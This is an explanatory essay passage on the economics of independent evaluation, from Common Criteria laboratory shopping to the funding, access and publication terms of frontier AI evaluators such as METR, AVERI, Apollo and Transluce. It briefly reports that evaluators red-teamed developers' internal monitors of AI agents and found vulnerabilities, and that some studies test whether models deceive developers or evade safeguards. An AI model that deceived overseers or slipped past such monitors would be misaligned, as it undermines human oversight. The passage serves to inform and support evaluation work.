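Collaborative protection profiles, which began to appear in 2015, were an attempt to stop companies from using evaluations against their competitors. Firms in an industry would write one profile for each class of product, with help from governments and academics, and the profile would replace the seven assurance levels. The profiles also leave laboratories less discretion. atsec's *Reflections on Security Assurance*, written from the viewpoint of an evaluation laboratory, explains that American evaluations are now more or less compliance testing against approved profiles. Such testing is more objective but less flexible than an open-ended search for weaknesses, which demands more skill from the evaluator and more evidence from the vendor.

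When the test is fixed, vendors gain less from finding a lenient laboratory and more from influencing the profile. Anderson thought this had happened by 2020, writing that vendor interests had "completely captured" the system outside Europe. Japanese companies were selling certified fax machines that did not encrypt faxes and did only what any fax machine would be expected to do. Most customers could not tell a certificate under one of the new profiles from one awarded after a more demanding evaluation under the old rules.

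Britain had promoted the collaborative profiles, but by 2017 its officials had concluded that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. When GCHQ withdrew in 2019, it stopped licensing laboratories and approving certificates, though British organisations could still use certificates from abroad. The government shifted its attention from products to how companies manage security. Its Cyber Essentials scheme covers basic precautions and checks much less than a Common Criteria evaluation, but it is far cheaper. In 2020, a self-certification validated by somebody else cost £300.

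The European Union chose to keep certification and centralise it. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in charge of a new certification framework. Officials were still working out the details in 2020, when Anderson described the plan as "one more heave". Vendors would assess their own products at the "basic" level and take responsibility for the result. The "substantial" level would involve a check of the security functions. At the "high" level, ENISA would take over the supervision of smartcards and similar equipment from SOG-IS. Anderson describes a change in who supervises the laboratories but mentions no change in who pays them.

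### Giving control to buyers who bear the loss

Anderson and Fuloria proposed a different arrangement for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, refineries and factories, in which the companies that own the plants would drive certification. The owners buy the equipment, understand it well and suffer the loss if a saboteur causes damage. Anderson and Fuloria saw no harm in competition between certifiers under these conditions, and thought that regulating the certifiers would very likely be a mistake.

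The oil company Shell was already doing something like this. It had agreed with Wurldtech, a private certifier, to push for Wurldtech's certification in Shell's purchasing requirements. The vendor might still pay the certifier, but a certificate that Shell did not trust would not help the vendor win Shell's business. This is close to the condition under which a strict certifier is rewarded in Lerner and Tirole's model. The test was early and limited, since Wurldtech and its main competitor certified only basic communication protocols. ABB, which makes control systems and had a product certified by both firms, funded Fuloria's research.

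The remedy needs a relying party with enough knowledge and buying power to insist on a good evaluation. Shell has these, but a customer typing a PIN into a shop's card terminal does not. For payment systems, Murdoch and colleagues suggested that manufacturers should perhaps no longer be free to choose the laboratory and the type and level of certification.

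## Who pays for outside evaluation of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers build AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Outside evaluators test these systems for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and check whether the developers' safeguards work. Some writers on these evaluations share Anderson's worry about vendor-paid evaluators, but they base their arguments on credit ratings and financial auditing.

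*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Neither paper mentions Ross Anderson when making the argument, and the argument's resemblance to his account of laboratory shopping does not show that he influenced it.

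The pressure on evaluators may be stronger in AI than it was under the Common Criteria. An evaluation laboratory that lost one vendor could look for work from many others. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of its potential clients.

### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so donations can support a substantial evaluator as long as donors remain interested. But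 METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 as a think tank that promotes auditing and plans some pilot audits of its own. AVERI accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR, it takes donations from non-executive staff at frontier companies. METR's rule is stricter, because an employee who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in its success. Brundage adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding and that five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered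 credits.

Free tokens cannot pay salaries, but the number a developer donates can affect the result of an evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that donated too few tokens could make its model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. An evaluator with METR's income can buy more tokens for models that are on sale, but money from donors cannot buy it access to unreleased ones.

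### Payment under safeguards

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors money, credits or both, though some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the results. This rules out paying only for a good report, but it leaves the incentive that worried Anderson, the hope of another contract, because OpenAI still decides whom to hire next.

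OpenAI's contracts also give it control over publication. In the excerpts it has released, the assessor is a "Supplier" and may publish research based on the work only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the supplier's work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such a review.

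Another safeguard is to limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from developers, so that it does not depend on them. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets out a policy of charging for-profit developers market rates where practical and capping their combined share of its revenue at 10%.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has a looser test, that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic works with METR and the consulting firm Accenture, and Kalkar and colleagues cite the Accenture arrangement as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI company, but Arthur Andersen was also a large firm and still failed as Enron's auditor.

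Evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's work. Transluce, another founding member, will use it to document the terms of an assessment inside OpenAI. This documentation lets readers discount a report if the conditions were poor, though the evaluator may still want to be invited back. Brundage, whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

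### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to go on paying for evaluations but to lose their choice of evaluator. Their pooled fund would work as follows:

1. A law requires the companies to pay fees in advance. The fees depend on the expected work, including how many families of models a company has and how complex they are to assess.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither companies nor evaluators have any part in governing it, and a public body approves its budget.
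3. A separately governed designation body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kind of work.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan. An independent committee checks their expertise, security and methods before it compares prices, and it can rotate the work among those who qualify.
5. The company may object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. It may not pick a replacement.
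6. The administrator pays the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence, whatever the findings are.
7. The designation body reviews a sample of assessments. If it finds serious faults, it can order more testing at the evaluator's expense, stop new assignments or withdraw the designation.

Part of the fund would be set aside for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this.

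The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues resembles the new audit rules in the Gujarat experiment, but those rules included bonuses for accuracy, whereas the proposal would forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each failure it finds might pad its report with trivial ones. But an evaluator on a flat fee has little reason to look beyond its approved plan, so the proposal depends heavily on how well the designation body reviews the work.

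The precedents support only parts of the plan. Compulsory fees fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies, but those companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but a public agency does the reviewing. Neither is an example of a fund that assigns private evaluators.

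There may also be too few evaluators to rotate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. For some risks, a committee might have only one or two qualified bidders.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any payment model. They list insurers, pools run by regulators, levies on the industry and payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors as possible sources of money, and say there is too little evidence to choose among them. They do think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants an accurate report, as the American fire insurers did, though it has less reason to care about harms its policies exclude. (Two of the paper's many authors work at the AI Underwriting Company,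 which is also one of AVERI's donors.)

Regardless of who pays, they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### What developers control without paying

Even an evaluator that takes no fee might not be independent, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model. The need for access can therefore put the same pressure on an evaluator as a fee.

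Developers also control the timing of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

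In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow this. The next month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six also received company equipment and workspace. On November 16 OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

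The terms of five evaluations from 2026 show how access and control over publication have varied. METR carried out the first three.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
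| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

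The details come from METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol; *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); and the other evaluators' accounts of their agreements.

OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over its embedded assessment pilots. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff are taking no payment, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication. However, Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

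Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might not be able to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

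In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic says some of the information its evaluators see is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. A redaction therefore doesn't necessarily mean the company is hiding bad news, but the public can't easily tell when it does.

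### METR's finding about Anthropic's risk report

In November 2026 METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

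In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number but suggested a speed-up further below the threshold of two.

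In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the true rate could have been well below double. The same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

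METR relied on Anthropic for its internal data and still published an unwelcome conclusion, which is evidence that dependence on access does not always silence an evaluator. In 2026 METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both. These were unpaid reviewers trying to make a system fail, as Anderson recommended, though they needed the companies to give them access.

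But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main question. They are better off than the bank customers who could not see the evaluation reports used against them, because METR could say that Anthropic had removed important evidence and describe some of it. The redactions varied with the subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

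METR may also be unusually able to resist pressure because of its reputation and its income from donors. If an evaluator softened its findings to keep its access, the public record would not show it, so the published reports are a biased sample.

### Laws that require or license evaluators

A law can weaken a developer's control over access by making evaluation compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues describe three American measures that differ on this point. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have qualified, independent third parties audit catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress the same month, would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

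California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official designation for evaluators that show a state agency they have expertise, independence and documented methods. The designation might help customers or insurers choose whose reports to trust, but SB 813 does not require any company to use a designated evaluator, so a developer that dislikes them can do without them.

The measures do less to change who chooses and pays evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues, writing after both state laws had passed, still describe a market in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Many of the bodies their pooled fund would need, including the administrator, do not yet exist or lack the necessary authority. Connecticut comes closer to taking the choice away from developers, with a pilot programme that lets the state select up to five evaluators.

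A compulsory audit could even make developers more likely to shop for a lenient evaluator. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation may want a strict one to impress customers, but one that needs a report every year to satisfy the law may prefer the most lenient qualified auditor. An authority that licenses auditors could revoke the licences of lenient ones. This was also possible under the Common Criteria, but Anderson and his colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence.
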